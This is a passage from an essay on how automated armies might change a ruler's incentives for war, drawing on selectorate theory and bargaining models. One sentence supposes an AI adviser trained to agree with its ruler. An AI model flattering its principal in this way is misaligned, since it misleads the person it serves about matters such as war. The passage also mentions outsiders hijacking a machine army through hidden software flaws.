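A ruler who needed no supporters would have no reason to buy loyalty, so she would keep all the spoils and pay the whole financial cost. This could make her less eager to fight than a leader with a few supporters. In the opening example, victory was worth $200 to the ten supporters together, apart from spoils, so they favoured a $300 effort if it would bring more than $100 in spoils. Victory would be worth $20 to a ruler who considered only herself, so she would need more than $280 in spoils. If she were already rich, she might not fight even for that.

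By Jackson and Morelli's definition, a ruler who received all of a war's gains and bore all of its losses would have no political bias. Two such rulers could always find a payment that both preferred to war, as long as they knew each other's strength and could trust each other's promises. They would resemble the unitary, rational states in Fearon's account of why war is a puzzle. But a real ruler would not bear all the losses. She would pay for the robots and lose the taxes from a ruined city, but the deaths of the people there would be a loss to her only if she cared about them or still needed their work.

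A ruler with an automated army could lose everything in a defeat, so she should be cautious about wars of choice, but she could be dangerous when she feels threatened. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that outsiders could take control of such an army through a cyberattack or a hidden flaw in its software. A ruler who suspected a neighbour of preparing such an attack might strike while her machines still obeyed her.

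The closest historical evidence comes from personal dictatorships, which Weeks and Kim found especially likely to start disputes. But even these dictators depended on guards and officials, and some of their aggression may reflect mistakes that subordinates were too frightened to correct. A well-built AI adviser might give a ruler more honest reports than her generals did, but she could also train it to agree with her.

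Beyond greed and fear, much would depend on what the ruler wanted. Louis XIV of France reportedly admitted on his deathbed that he had been too fond of war. A ruler with that taste and an army of machines could fight for glory, revenge or a religious cause, even at a financial loss. Another might want only comfort and safety, and leave her neighbours alone for decades. Selectorate theory can predict that either ruler would fight hard against an invader who meant to depose her, but not which of them would start a war that no one at home could punish her for losing.
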